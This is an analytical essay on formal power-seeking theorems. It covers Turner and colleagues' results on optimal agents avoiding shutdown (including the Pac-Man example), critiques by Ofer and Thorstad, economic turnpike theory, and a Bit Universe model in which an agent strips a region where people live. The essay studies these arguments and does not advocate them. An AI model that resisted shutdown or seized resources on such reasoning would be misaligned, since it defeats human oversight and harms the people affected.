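Each of these comparisons covers only two states. Most distributions give "off" no more POWER than lower left, and most give lower left no more than lower right. But the two majorities may not contain exactly the same distributions, so Turner and colleagues can't conclude that most distributions rank all three states in that order.

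Proposition 6.9 is about actions. Suppose the visit distributions that begin with action *a* in state *s* contain a copy of those that begin with action *a′*. The proposition then draws two conclusions, each of which requires a condition on the reachable sets:

- If the agent can't return to *s* after *a′*, meaning that *s* is not in REACH(*s*, *a′*), then *a* leads to at least as much POWER as *a′* on average, for most distributions.
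- If the agent can only get from *s* to the states in REACH(*s*, *a*) and REACH(*s*, *a′*) by taking *a*, *a′* or an equivalent action, then *a* is at least as likely as *a′* to be optimal, for most distributions.

Going right and going left meet both conditions, since no move leads back to the start and each room has only one entrance.

To see why the second condition matters, we can add another exit that takes the agent straight to either spot in the right room without passing through the door. A goal that rewards only lower left still favours the left exit. After the exchange it rewards only lower right, but the new exit gets the agent there a step sooner than the right door does. The room on the right is as good as before, but the exchanged goal now favours the new exit, so the right exit doesn't gain a goal to match the one that favours the left.

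Turner and colleagues also apply the proposition to a robot crossing a room that contains a vase. They suggest that optimal policies tend not to break the vase immediately, because breaking it would only remove options.

### Where far-sighted agents settle

Proposition 6.9 requires visit distributions to match step by step, and this condition is hard to satisfy. If the corridor to the right room were one step longer than the one to the left room, the timing would differ and no relabelling would work. A one-step delay doesn't affect long-run average reward, so Turner and colleagues have a more widely applicable result for agents that maximise that average. It uses recurrent state distributions, the long-run shares of time spent in each state.

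Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of these long-run patterns. Suppose the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one, and neither set shares any states with the remaining non-dominated patterns. Then, for most goals, the larger set is at least as likely to contain an optimal pattern, regardless of how long the route to each pattern is.

Many environments have the repetition this theorem needs. For example, if a robot can settle in any of three similar rooms, its long-run patterns divide into three matching groups, one for each room. Any two groups together contain a copy of the third.

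Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to a single resting state, a state where the agent can stay indefinitely. If the agent can reach at least two resting states, then for most goals it does at least as well by settling somewhere other than a given one. If it can reach at least three, it is not true that for most goals it does at least as well by settling in the given one.

We can calculate how often each exit is best in the three-way environment. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently from between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the agent maximises average reward. The start and the doors don't matter, which leaves five states.

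- Staying at lower left is best when it has the highest of the five rewards. This happens 1/5 of the time, or for 20% of goals.
- Alternating in the left room is best when upper left has a higher reward than lower left and the average of the two beats the other three rewards. If that average is *m*, the other three all fall below it with probability *m*³. The mean of *m*³ over all pairs of draws is 3/16, and upper left is the higher of the pair half the time, so the result is 3/32, or 9.4%.
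- The other 70.6% divides equally between staying at upper right, staying at lower right and being off, since nothing distinguishes these three. Each is best for 23.5% of goals.

| Exit | Share of goals for which it is best |
|---|---|
| Right | 47.1% |
| Left | 29.4% |
| Shutdown | 23.5% |

Going right is best for more goals than either other exit, but for fewer than half of all goals. The differences also depend on the agent looking ahead. If the discount rate is close to 0, only the reward of the next state matters, and that state will be the left door, the right door or "off". Each is then best for a third of goals.

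The calculation is simpler if the agent chooses among *k* resting states with no alternation. Shutdown is one of the *k*, so it is best for 1/*k* of goals. That is half of them if there is only one alternative, but 0.1% if there are 999. The result holds even without uniform random rewards, because for any goal that gives every state a different reward, each of the *k* resting states has the highest reward in an equal share of that goal's orbit.

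The corollary is about where agents end up, so applying it to shutdown takes one more step. It implies that a robot tends not to stay in the middle of a room forever, but the robot may still idle there for a while before moving on. A robot can't move on once it is off, so if it tends not to end up off, it must tend not to enter that state at all. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents maximising average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them, if they physically could.

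### Pac-Man

Turner and colleagues' largest example is Pac-Man, a video game where the player moves through a maze and avoids ghosts. They keep the rules of movement but replace the usual score with all possible reward functions over the game's states. When a ghost catches the player, the game enters a "game over" state that shows the final position and never changes. In the situation they describe, the player dies immediately after going left but can reach thousands of other long-run patterns by going in other directions.

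For some reward functions, the agent should go left because that particular "game over" screen is the best state to reach. But the screen is only one of a great many resting states, so corollary 6.14 implies that agents maximising average reward tend not to go left. They therefore tend to avoid the ghost, even though most of the reward functions have nothing to do with eating pellets or scoring points.

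This claim is about one immediate death. Each later death leaves the maze in a different arrangement, so it has its own "game over" screen, and staying alive keeps those screens reachable. An agent could avoid the ghost on the left so that it can be caught somewhere else an hour later, because it prefers how the maze looks then. In this example, survival is useful because it lets the agent choose among endings, and many of the goals that favour avoiding the immediate death don't favour surviving forever.

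### How large is the majority?

An agent with a thousand ways to live and one way to die seems to have a stronger reason to stay alive than an agent with two ways to live. In both cases, though, the original theorems guarantee only that staying alive is better for at least half of the goals for which the choice matters. Turner and colleagues asked whether an environment with a million suitable relabellings would guarantee a larger majority than an environment with one.

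If the larger set contains *n* separate copies of the smaller one, then every orbit has at least *n* times as many goals that favor the larger set as goals that favor the smaller. Turner announced this result in a blog post, *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*. The published proof is in an appendix to Turner and Tadepalli (2022), *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*.

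Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with a simplified Pac-Man that has three outcomes: death, a cherry and an apple. Suppose a utility function gives death 10 and the two fruits 5 and 0. Swapping death's number with either fruit's gives a new utility function under which staying alive is best. These swaps turn each utility function that makes death best into two different ones that make a fruit best. Of the six ways to assign the three numbers, two make death best and four make a fruit best.

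The same method gives minimum ratios for the three-way environment, which one can compare with the actual ratios under uniform random rewards:

| Comparison | Copies | Guaranteed ratio | Actual ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right against left | 1 | 1 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |
| Left against shutdown | 1 | 1 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| Right against shutdown | 2 | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| Either room against shutdown | 3 | 3 to 1 | 3.2 to 1 |

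The last row means that avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least three quarters of every orbit. The original theorem guaranteed only half.

The guarantee is calculated from whole copies, so it can be slightly too low. In Turner's example, an agent can reach 2 resting states if it dies and 51 if it lives. The 51 contain 25 separate pairs, with one state left over, so living is optimal for at least 25/26 of each orbit. He conjectures that the true bound is 51/53, less than a tenth of a percentage point higher. Multiplying the options on both sides by the same number doesn't change the guarantee, so one option against ten gives the same ratio as two against twenty.

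In large environments, the guaranteed majority is very large. Turner and Tadepalli say that perhaps only one in a million reward functions makes it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately. In the blog post, Turner extends this to the real world, where there are trillions of things to do while alive and few to do otherwise, and concludes that nearly all variants of any goal would favour survival. Tarsney, who uses finite decision trees instead of MDPs, likewise thinks that convergence results are more likely to predict what AI systems do if those systems have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. But the size of the majority depends on how many options each choice leaves open in a given description of the world, so it is only as meaningful as that description.

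### When gaining POWER is a detour

Optimal agents don't always head for the state with the most POWER. *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, a blog post about an earlier version of the theorems, explains why with an example that the AI researcher Rohin Shah suggested.

Someone can go to college, which leads to a choice of two careers, or to trade school, which leads to a third career but also allows them to go to college afterward. Trade school keeps all three careers open, while going straight to college leaves only two. If the value a person places on each career is an independent uniform draw from 0 to 1, and people care a great deal about the distant future, then POWER is 3/4 at trade school (the average of the highest of three draws) and 2/3 at college (the average of the highest of two). But each career is best for a third of people, so two thirds do better going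 straight to college, because trade school would delay the career they value most.

Turner and colleagues construct an MDP with the same figures, in which the action that leads to more POWER is optimal for only one third of reward functions. The two measures disagree because one counts only how many goals favour each action, whereas POWER also depends on how much reward the agent can obtain under each goal. An agent that goes through trade school can still get nearly everything that college offers, so its POWER is high, but a short delay is enough to make the other action optimal for most goals.

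The example rules out a general theorem that an agent will seek the future states with the most power or resources, because those states may be too far out of the way. Gallow's AI that has to fetch milk quickly is in a similar position.

Theorem 6.13 is consistent with this because it concerns where agents settle, not how they get there. The two measures do agree at a fork, where the actions lead to separate sets of long-run patterns and one set contains a copy of the other. The action with the larger set then tends to lead to more POWER and to be optimal for an agent that maximises average reward. Turner and colleagues think such forks are fairly common where actions are irreversible, and shutdown is a clear example. College and trade school are not such a fork, because a person who chooses trade school can still go to college.

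### What the theorems assume

The theorems apply to finite environments in which the agent always knows what state it is in, and Turner and colleagues note that most real tasks don't meet these conditions. The environment also needs exact symmetries, which irregular chance events can destroy. Suppose an agent trying to stay at lower left slips to the upper spot once in every hundred steps. Its long-run pattern is now about 99% lower and 1% upper, and no policy in the right room has that exact pattern. The right-hand set therefore no longer contains a copy of the left-hand one, and the theorem no longer applies, even though the left room has become no more useful. Turner expects environments that almost have the required symmetries to almost obey the theorems, at least for uniform random rewards, but only sketches an argument for this.

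The agent also has to follow an optimal policy. Turner says he can relax this requirement to very nearly optimal policies, but the permitted shortfall may be extremely small. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to extend to learned policies but do not prove it.

*From single choice to successive choices* describes the results as applying to one decision at a time. Even if most goals favour keeping options open at each of ten decisions, most may not favour it at all ten, because different goals could make up the majority each time. Turner's blog post argues that this is less of a problem for survival. If staying alive is strictly better than death for 99.99% of the variants of a goal, then those same variants favour avoiding death in whatever situation the agent is in. This seems right as long as the agent can still reach one of the better outcomes, but it doesn't show that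 the agent will make the move with the most POWER each time.

The vote also gives every member of an orbit the same weight. AI designers don't pick reward functions from an orbit at random, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good ones. They reply that it may still be hard to find members that don't reward harmful power-seeking. The difficulty depends on which goals designers can express and how they describe the world, neither of which the theorems address.

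A tendency to avoid shutdown also doesn't imply a tendency to take things from people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that when the discount rate is near 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but as Thorstad notes, they give no extended argument for this. Turner and colleagues also say that they do not yet formally understand when policies that seek POWER would disempower others.

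Turner has drawn very different practical conclusions from this work at different times. In his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. In May 2023 he added a note to the blog post about larger majorities, calling it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He objected that the post treats reward functions as an agent's goals and assumes optimal policies, whereas reward in training usually serves to update the network that produces the agent's behaviour.

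## Does the result depend on how the world and its goals are described?

Yes, and it can depend on details that make no practical difference to the agent. The theorems hold in every finite MDP that meets their symmetry conditions, but two people can describe the same situation as different MDPs and get different majorities. How much this matters depends on whether one description is better than the others and whether counting reward functions is any guide to the goals agents are likely to have.

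### Adding a diary

An online commenter, Ofer, raised the problem with the example of a student who writes about every action "in a blog that no one reads". Turner quotes the argument in *MDPs are not subjective*, and a forum version of the post, *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, credits it to Ofer. If the modeller includes the blog in each state, the student can never return to an earlier state, because each action makes the blog longer. Two different series of actions also can't lead to the same state. The state graph becomes a tree in which every state has the same number of branches and the same POWER.

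For example, suppose the robot at the desk has two buttons, A and B. At the desk, A switches the robot off and B takes it to the corridor. In the corridor, A leads to the club and B to the library. Once the robot is off or has reached the club or the library, neither button does anything.

Now add a log of the robot's first two choices, including any choice it makes after it has switched off. "Off" becomes two final states, one with the log AA and one with AB. The club always has the log BA and the library BB, so they remain single states. Under uniform random rewards, the figures for a robot that maximises average reward are:

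| | Without the log | With the log |
|---|---|---|
| POWER after switching off | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| POWER in the corridor | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Share of goals for which switching off is best | 1/3 | 1/2 |

With the log, each branch contains a copy of the other, so the theorem applies in both directions and every orbit is tied. A longer log gives the same result, because half of the 2ⁿ final states after *n* choices have logs that begin with A.

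In comments exchanged with Ofer, Turner accepted the calculation. He pointed out that the theorems apply only where the environment has the right symmetries, and said he would expect no instrumental convergence in a world with such a log unless one restricted the reward functions. Giving every logged state its own random reward also changes which goals are counted. In the original world, being off was worth the same whatever the robot had chosen before. If the two "off" states get the same random reward, switching off is again best for only a third of goals.

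Ofer thought this conceded too much. Anyone can add a log to any environment, and it is hard to believe that doing so would make the instrumental convergence thesis stop holding there. The real world might already contain something like a log. A security camera records much of what a robot does, and if the laws of physics are deterministic and reversible, one could in principle work out most of an agent's past actions from the present state of the world.

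Turner replied that a camera can't record the choices of an agent that no longer exists, whereas Ofer's log goes on recording them. If a log with room for n entries stops when the robot switches off, there is one final state with the robot off and 2ⁿ⁻¹ with it on. With ten entries, switching off is then best for only one goal in 513. If the entries continue after shutdown, there is no longer a majority of goals for which staying on is best, even though nobody reads the log.

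Ofer answered that the robot could instead be locked in a box where it still makes choices and something records them, but where it can't affect anything outside. For most practical purposes this robot is switched off, yet counting states gives it as many futures as a free one.

### Where the states come from

Turner once agreed that the theorems depend on subjective modelling decisions, but he argues against this in *MDPs are not subjective*. An AI system receives observations and sends out actions in particular formats. According to Turner, these formats and the way the environment responds determine the MDP, provided that the agent sees the whole state and that what happens next depends only on that state and the agent's latest action.

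Turner considers a critic who says that the screen Pac-Man reaches when the red ghost catches him is secretly "5 googolplex" different states. (A googolplex is 1 followed by a googol zeros, and a googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros.) Turner agrees that if this were true, most reward functions would favour dying immediately. But the critic's claim is about how the system encodes the game, so it can be checked, and it is false.

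This answer rules out imaginary states, but someone still has to choose the encoding. One reader of the post suggested a version of Pac-Man with only three states: the start, caught by the ghost, and alive ever after. Dying and surviving then lead to one resting state each, so it is no longer true that most goals favor survival. Turner replied that he wasn't claiming there is one correct encoding. To predict what future agents will do, one has to use the encodings those agents will have, and which encodings they will have is an empirical question.

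For some systems, though, a realistic encoding gives a tree. Ofer's example is a sales chatbot whose state is everything it and the customer have written so far. If the text can continue after the customer closes the browser window, nothing the chatbot writes can reduce its options, so POWER is constant. Turner agreed and concluded that this MDP has no convergent goals. Ofer objected that a very capable chatbot rewarded for the customer's payments might still have reason to take over computers and stop anyone from interfering. Turner replied that this is a fact about one reward function, and that most reward functions over strings of text favour nothing in particular.

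Turner seems right about the count, but Ofer's example is the one people worry about. A company is much more likely to reward a chatbot for sales than for producing an arbitrary string of letters. To use the encoding as a guide to likely goals, Turner would have to assume that an agent might care about any difference its encoding can represent. This isn't plausible for a robot with a camera, which can distinguish an enormous number of images that differ only by a few specks of noise.

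### Dreamland

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, proposes building real states instead of relying on imaginary ones. In the environment with two rooms and a shutdown exit, he replaces the single "off" state with a large network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move between any two Dreamland states in one step, but it can never leave Dreamland. Each state corresponds to some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

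If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent can do in either room. Three states are enough if the agent can also stay in each one. The theorem then implies that entering Dreamland is best for most goals, in the same sense that avoiding shutdown was. If rewards are uniformly random and the agent maximises average reward, shutting down is best for 23.5% of goals when "off" is a single state, while entering Dreamland is best for about 97% when it has 96 states.

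Thorstad presents this as a dilemma for Turner and colleagues. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, the danger is easy to remove, because people could teach AI systems about Dreamland and let them retire there. They could instead say that a sophisticated agent would notice that all these states are much the same and value them about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy for this answer, but thinks it gives up the argument from counting states. If a large network of similar states is worth no more to an agent than a single "off" state, then we can infer little about whether the agent will avoid shutdown from the fact that shutdown is a single state.

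The result also requires that an agent lose access to Dreamland for good if it enters one of the rooms instead, as it does in Thorstad's environment. If Dreamland stayed open, an agent that maximises average reward could put off entering for as long as it liked, even if its favourite state was there. Most random goals would still favour ending up in Dreamland eventually, but that wouldn't help someone who needs to turn the agent off today.

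### Goals about things in the world

The best reply to both the log and Dreamland is that real goals are about physical features of the world. People reward a program that plays football for touchdowns and a robot hand for solving a Rubik's cube. Turner has made this point himself, and he considers most ways of rearranging such rewards among the states of the world implausible as objectives. They would be extremely complicated, giving one arrangement of atoms a high reward and another a low one without any simple rule.

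If goals concern features, adding a log changes nothing unless the goal is about the log. Dreamland also becomes a single outcome for an agent that wants paperclips, since none of its states contain any, so the agent has no more reason to go there than to shut down. Dreamland would attract only agents that care which sheep they count, which answers the first half of Thorstad's dilemma. But this also means accepting the second half, because the number of states can no longer support the conclusion. One has to count combinations of features instead.

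In one of Turner's examples, a small grid, an agent that goes left can reach a triangle, and an agent that goes right can reach a circle or a star. Counting individual states guarantees only that going right is optimal for at least half of each orbit. If the goal depends only on which shape the agent is standing on, the guarantee rises to two thirds. Other choices of features can lower the guarantee. In another of Turner's examples, the only features are "alive" and "dead", and the guarantee is one to one, even in an environment where counting states gives a thousand to one or more.

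Another example is StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players collect resources and fight. Suppose training rewards an agent for the resources it has at the end, with a positive or negative weight for each type. If any weight is positive, Turner expects the agent to learn to collect that resource, which it can't do if it has lost. Rearranging the weights changes which resource it wants but not its reason to survive. If all the weights are negative, he expects it to learn to get rid of its resources and then not care whether it loses. The argument that the agent will try to survive therefore assumes that someone will want it to have more of at least one resource.

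That assumption is reasonable for many goals, but the reply needs something like it each time. Anyone making it has to identify features that people or training processes are likely to make an agent care about, and show that the agent can do more about them if it stays on. Some goals fail this test. For example, a rule against lying is about the agent's own actions, so an agent that has been switched off still complies with it.

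### An agent with only one goal

Thorstad's other objection would apply even if everyone agreed on the states. In his later article he calls it "motivational inertness", meaning that facts about permuted goals do not motivate an agent that has its own goal. His example is the goal described earlier, which gives an agent a reward of 3 when it is off, 2 at either left spot, 1 at either right spot and 0 elsewhere. Being off is best under this goal, but swapping two of the rewards can make either room best instead.

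The rewards can be arranged among the eight states in 1,680 ways. If the agent maximises average reward, staying on is better than shutting down for 1,210 of them, shutting down is better for 321, and the two are equally good for 149. But an agent with the original goal shuts down, and the other 1,679 arrangements do not affect what it does.

Turner and colleagues say that their results apply even when we know which reward function the agent will optimise. This is true, but in that case the results only describe other reward functions in the same orbit. To predict anything about the agent itself, one can work out its optimal policy.

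In the earlier paper, Thorstad distinguishes two readings of claims about most permutations. On the internal reading, they are about an agent that is unsure of its rewards. Such an agent already accounts for that uncertainty when it calculates expected reward, so the permutations give it nothing further to consider. On the external reading, the claims are about the people and circumstances that produced the agent, which could easily have differed and given it one of the permuted goals. Only the external reading supports a warning about AI, and it requires an assumption about how easily the goals could have differed.

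Thorstad illustrates the problem with the choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her, which he values at 1 and −100. Swapping the values gives someone who likes robbing old ladies and hates helping them, but Thorstad does not think he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 gives 24 ways to assign the four values to the four acts, and in 18 of them some crime is the best option. A longer list of crimes would increase that share, but it would hardly make Thorstad more likely to be a criminal.

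He thinks the same is true of a superintelligent agent that prefers being shut down to disempowering humanity. It could reliably reach that conclusion even if its capacity for moral learning and its training data were far from perfect. This claim is less secure than the example about the old lady. It seems so unlikely that Thorstad could have had the opposite values because we have long experience of how people turn out under different upbringings, and we have no comparable record for superintelligent agents. Still, the objection shows that counting permutations can't fill that gap.

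### Replacing the count with a probability

Turner and colleagues count every member of an orbit equally, but acknowledge in a footnote that designers may be more likely to specify some members than others. Their definitions of POWER and of the probability that an action is optimal both depend on a distribution over reward functions, so one can replace the equal weights with an estimate of how likely each goal is.

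Ofer suggested weighting each goal by the probability of encountering an AI system that pursues it, and expected this to favour goals with short descriptions. Turner agreed that such a distribution could be used, but doubted it would have the effect Ofer wanted, because some goals about an agent's past actions are also simple. The example with two buttons suggests that these goals need not weaken the result much. A goal that rewards A as the first entry in the log is as simple as one that rewards B, so the two cancel out. If 90% of the probability goes to random goals about where the robot is, and 10% to random goals about the full log, switching off is best with probability 0.9 × 1/3 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.35, compared with 1/3 if no goals concern the log.

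The pairing argument behind the theorems can also hold when goals are weighted unequally. Turner has shown that it still works when one counts only plausible goals, as long as every plausible goal that favours the smaller set of options has plausible partners that favour the larger one. A similar calculation works with probabilities. If each goal that favours shutdown has 1,000 partners of its own that favour staying on, and designers are 100 times more likely to produce the shutdown goal than any particular partner, staying on is still at least ten times as likely to be best (1,000/100 = 10).

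Turner and Thorstad would disagree about where the figure of 100 comes from and whether it stays fixed as the number of partners grows. If each additional outcome is something else an agent could realistically come to want, then more outcomes mean more ways for a design to go wrong, and a large environment gives a strong reason to expect agents to avoid shutdown. But if additional outcomes only divide the same possibilities more finely, each partner becomes less likely as their number increases, and their total probability stays the same. Longer lists of crimes and extra entries in a log that nobody reads seem to only divide possibilities in this way. New materials, places and technologies are more likely to add to what agents could want, since people may well build agents that want them.

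## Why would scarce resources push agents with different goals onto the same path?

When an agent can use resources to get more resources, it often achieves most by building up a stock first and spending it on its goal at the end. An agent with a completely different goal may follow the same plan until the last step. This argument is about agents that own little but always find the best plan. Because it starts from what a particular agent wants, it avoids the objection that an agent isn't motivated by goals it doesn't have. But it has to make assumptions about what the agent wants and how resources behave.

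### One unit and five periods

Two agents each start with one unit of a resource and have five periods. In each period, an agent can either double its stock or convert all of it into the good it wants, which ends the process. One agent wants as much of good A as possible, and the other wants as much of good B. Both do best by doubling four times and converting all 16 units in the fifth period. Until they convert, their stocks are identical, and an observer couldn't tell the agents apart.

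The agents share the whole path only because each wants as much as possible. There are ten ways to finish with some A or B: 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 units of either. If an agent ranks these ten outcomes at random, its favourite has an 80% chance of requiring at least one doubling, but only a 20% chance of requiring four. Counting outcomes, as Turner and colleagues do, therefore gives much more reason to expect agents to share the first doubling than to share all four.

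Risk can also push the agents onto different paths. If each investment doubles the agent's resources with probability *p* and otherwise loses them all, each unit invested becomes 2*p* units on average.

| Chance of success | Convert at once | Invest four times (average) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 10.5 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |

Investing increases an agent's expected resources only if 2*p* is greater than 1. Below that, both agents convert their single unit immediately, so their paths diverge in the first period. Just above it, they share a path but usually end up with nothing. At *p* = 0.6, all four investments succeed only 13% of the time.

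Some agents would turn that gamble down. If an agent's value for units grows with the square root of the amount, it values four units only twice as much as one, and investing is the better choice only if *p* is above about 0.71. At *p* = 0.6, this agent converts at once, while an agent that values every unit equally invests, even if both want A. Impatience can also make an agent convert at once. If an agent values every unit equally but discounts value by a factor of γ per period, investing is the better choice only if 2*p*γ is greater than 1.

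### Turnpikes in economic growth

Economists studied this kind of convergence long before the debate about AI. In *Linear Programming and Economic Analysis* (1958), Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow compared the fastest form of steady growth to a turnpike, an American toll road, with minor roads running alongside it. On a long enough journey, the best route takes the turnpike, "even if this means adding a little mileage at either end" (quoted in Trélat and Zuazua, *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond*, 2025). On a short journey, the best route may not use it.

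The comparison is about economies with several goods that help to produce one another. For example, an agent has *x* tools and *y* sacks of grain. In each period it uses up both stocks and makes a total of 4√(*xy*) new units, in any mix of tools and grain. One tool and one sack yield four units, so a balanced stock can double every period. Nine tools and one sack yield only 12 units, so that stock grows by 20%.

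If this agent starts with nine tools and one sack of grain and wants only tools, its best plan depends on how long it has. With one period, it makes 12 tools. With two, it makes six tools and six sacks, then turns those into 24 tools. With ten, it balances its stocks in the first period, keeps them balanced through the ninth, and makes only tools in the last. An agent that wants only grain would do the same until the last period.

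Radner (1973), in *Paths of Economic Growth that are Optimal*, a reprint of a 1961 article, proves a general theorem for agents that judge a path only by its final stocks. It uses the mathematician John von Neumann's model of a closed economy with constant returns to scale, where twice the inputs give twice the outputs. The von Neumann path is the fastest growth that keeps all stocks in fixed proportions. Under certain conditions, every best path stays close to the von Neumann path for all but a limited number of periods, and this limit doesn't depend on how long the path is. Radner names the two most restrictive conditions:

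- The agent's valuation of final stocks is homogeneous. In the simplest case, doubling every final stock doubles its value.
- At the prices that go with the von Neumann path, no other direction of growth is equally profitable.

The proof compares values at those prices, which are 1 for a tool and 1 for a sack in the example. A balanced stock doubles in value each period. If the agent has at least three times as much of one good as of the other, the value of its stock grows by a factor of at most 1.73, which is 87% of the maximum. An agent that starts with nine tools and one sack could throw away eight tools, losing four fifths of its initial value once, and then grow at the maximum rate. Its best path must do at least as well, so if it starts *n* periods with stocks this lopsided, 0.87ⁿ can't be less than 1/5. So *n* is at most 11, whether the agent has twenty periods or a thousand.

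Both conditions limit what the theorem implies for instrumental convergence. An agent that wants exactly 12 tools has no use for a thirteenth, so its valuation isn't homogeneous. It can get its 12 tools without ever balancing its stocks. The second condition would fail if every mix of tools and grain doubled each period. One agent could then hold only tools and another only grain without either losing anything.

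The agent also has to be able to reach the path. In the example, an agent with a tiny amount of both goods can grow as fast as a rich one, but an agent with ten tools and no grain can never produce anything. McKenzie's *Turnpike Theory* (1976) defines which stocks and paths are reachable and derives turnpike theorems from that definition. His model also allows conditions to change over time.

Economists now use "turnpike" for several kinds of clustering, which Khan and Piazza (2009) distinguish in *Classical Turnpike Theory and the Economics of Forestry*. Paths that start with the same stocks but have different targets may run close together early on. Paths that differ at both ends may run close together in the middle, and paths with no final date may approach one another in the distant future. Early clustering most closely matches the case of two agents that start with the same resources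 but have different goals.

Khan and Piazza prove results about the middle of the path that a forest planner follows. Even if the planner must return the forest exactly as it was, the best plan over a long horizon can be to convert it to the mix of tree ages with the highest sustained timber yield, then restore it at the end. So an agent whose goal is to leave the world as it found it may still reshape the world along the way, unless it also cares what state the world is in before the end.

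Agents that do care about the meantime may have different turnpikes. In an example from *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control* (Faulwasser and Grüne, 2020), a planner controls fishing in a habitat whose highest sustainable fish density is 5. The planner's running cost depends on the fish density, the fishing rate and the catch. From starting densities of 0.5, 2.5 and 4.5, the best plan moves the density to 2.75 and holds it there until near the end. But this level depends on the cost weights, and tripling the weight on fish density would lower the level to 2.25.

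Trélat and Zuazua's theorem has the same feature. It covers systems with linear dynamics and quadratic running costs in which the agent can steer from any state to any other. At time *t* in a long plan of length *T*, the distance from the turnpike is at most a constant times e^(−ν*t*) + e^(−ν(*T*−*t*)), where ν is positive. The constant depends on the start and end points, but the turnpike depends only on the dynamics and the running costs. Turnpike theorems therefore imply that agents with different starting points or final targets converge, but they don't imply this for agents that value the states in between differently.

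### Regions, resources and cheap lunches

Benson-Tilsen and Soares ask whether an agent will leave alone a part of the world it doesn't care about. They divide the universe into regions, each with its own state. At each step the agent chooses an action in every region, and a region's next state depends only on its current state and the action there. Regions affect one another only through the agent's resources.

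The agent divides its resources among the regions at each step. The resources it sends to a region determine which actions it can take there. The action and the region's state then determine which resources it gets back, and it adds these to any it held in reserve. A resource can be energy, matter, or a technology, such as a furnace for turning ore into steel. The model can represent space travel by giving the agent's actions no effect in a distant region until the agent has acquired and used the resources the journey requires.

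A strategy is a complete plan of actions and allocations that ends when the agent halts in every region. It is feasible if the agent allocates only resources it has and takes only actions that its allocations allow. More resources make more strategies feasible, which is close to Tarsney's idea of power as a larger set of choices. The agent assigns a separate utility to each region's final state and follows a feasible strategy with the highest total utility.

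The theorems use a few further definitions:

- An action is null if it brings in no new resources, and it preserves resources if the agent gets back everything it allocated.
- A cheap lunch is a plan for one region in which every action preserves resources and at least one brings in something new. A free lunch is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to begin with.
- A cheap lunch is compatible with a strategy if it uses only resources that the strategy doesn't need in other regions.
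- An agent is indifferent to a region if every state of that region has the same utility for it.

Picking fruit with a ladder is a "cheap lunch", because the agent gets the fruit and still has the ladder. Picking fruit up off the ground is a "free lunch", because it doesn't require a ladder. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also intend cheap lunches to include solar panels, which take energy to build and return it later. But their definition requires each action to return the resources it uses, so it covers the panels only if building them and recovering the energy count as one step.

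### When does an agent leave a region alone?

The first result is a lemma about adding a cheap lunch to an existing strategy. Suppose the strategy takes only null actions in a region, and the cheap lunch there is compatible with it. The combined strategy is still feasible, because at every step the agent has at least the resources it had under the original strategy and can still do everything it planned elsewhere. If the agent is indifferent to the region, the combined strategy is also just as good as the original.

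It follows directly that if some optimal strategy is compatible with a cheap lunch in a region to which the agent is indifferent, then some optimal strategy takes new resources from that region (Theorem 1). The agent doesn't have to take them, because leaving the region alone may be equally good.

Let *u* be the best result the agent can get elsewhere without any resources from the region. By Theorem 2, if a compatible cheap lunch in the region would supply the resources for a strategy elsewhere worth more than *u*, then every optimal strategy takes new resources from the region. This is because a strategy that takes nothing can't do better than *u* elsewhere, and an indifferent agent gets the same utility from the region whatever happens there.

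Theorem 3 extends this to agents that care about the region. Every optimal strategy still takes resources from the region if the utility gained elsewhere is greater than the difference in utility between the region's best and worst states.

An agent that picks a single apple in the region would satisfy the conclusion of all three theorems, so the theorems don't imply that an agent will take everything or do any damage. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's stronger claims, that an agent will strip or rebuild regions, rest on a worked example and an argument about the resources Earth offers.

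### The Bit Universe

In the worked example, each region is a row of *m* bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. At each step, the agent can burn one bit in each region, which permanently turns a 0 or 1 into X and yields a unit of energy. It can also spend a unit of energy in a region to flip a bit between 0 and 1. Its utility is the weighted sum of the number of 1s in each region.

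For example, suppose people live in region *h*, whose bits are 0101, and the only other region, *g*, has bits 0000. The agent starts with no energy. Each 1 in *g* is worth 1 to the agent, and each 1 in *h* is worth *w*.

| *w* | Region *h* at the end | 1s in *g* at the end | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | XXXX | 4 | 4 |
| 0.6 | X1X1 | 3 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 1111 | 1 | 9 |

An agent that doesn't care about *h* burns all of it and uses the energy to fill *g* with 1s. Without *h*, the best it could do is burn two bits in *g* to set the other two, for a total of 2, so Theorem 2 applies. Theorem 3 guarantees that the agent takes something from *h* if *w* is below 0.5, because the gain of 2 is then greater than the 4*w* at stake in *h*. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the agent still burns the 0s in *h* when *w* is 0.6. When *w* is 2, the agent takes nothing from *h* but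 still changes it by spending energy there.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove similar results for regions of any size. If the agent is indifferent to *h* and the other regions contain at least *m* zeros, it burns every bit in *h* except possibly one. If it gives *h* any positive weight, it leaves at most one 0 there, because if there were two, it could burn one to change the other. They conclude that people in *h* are unlikely to be satisfied, since human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's.

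Thorstad finds the indifferent case unsurprising, and compares it to his own lack of concern for the coffee beans he grinds every morning. For agents that do care, he points out that someone has to choose the weights. Human designers would presumably give a large weight to the region with humans in it, so resources would flow into *h*.

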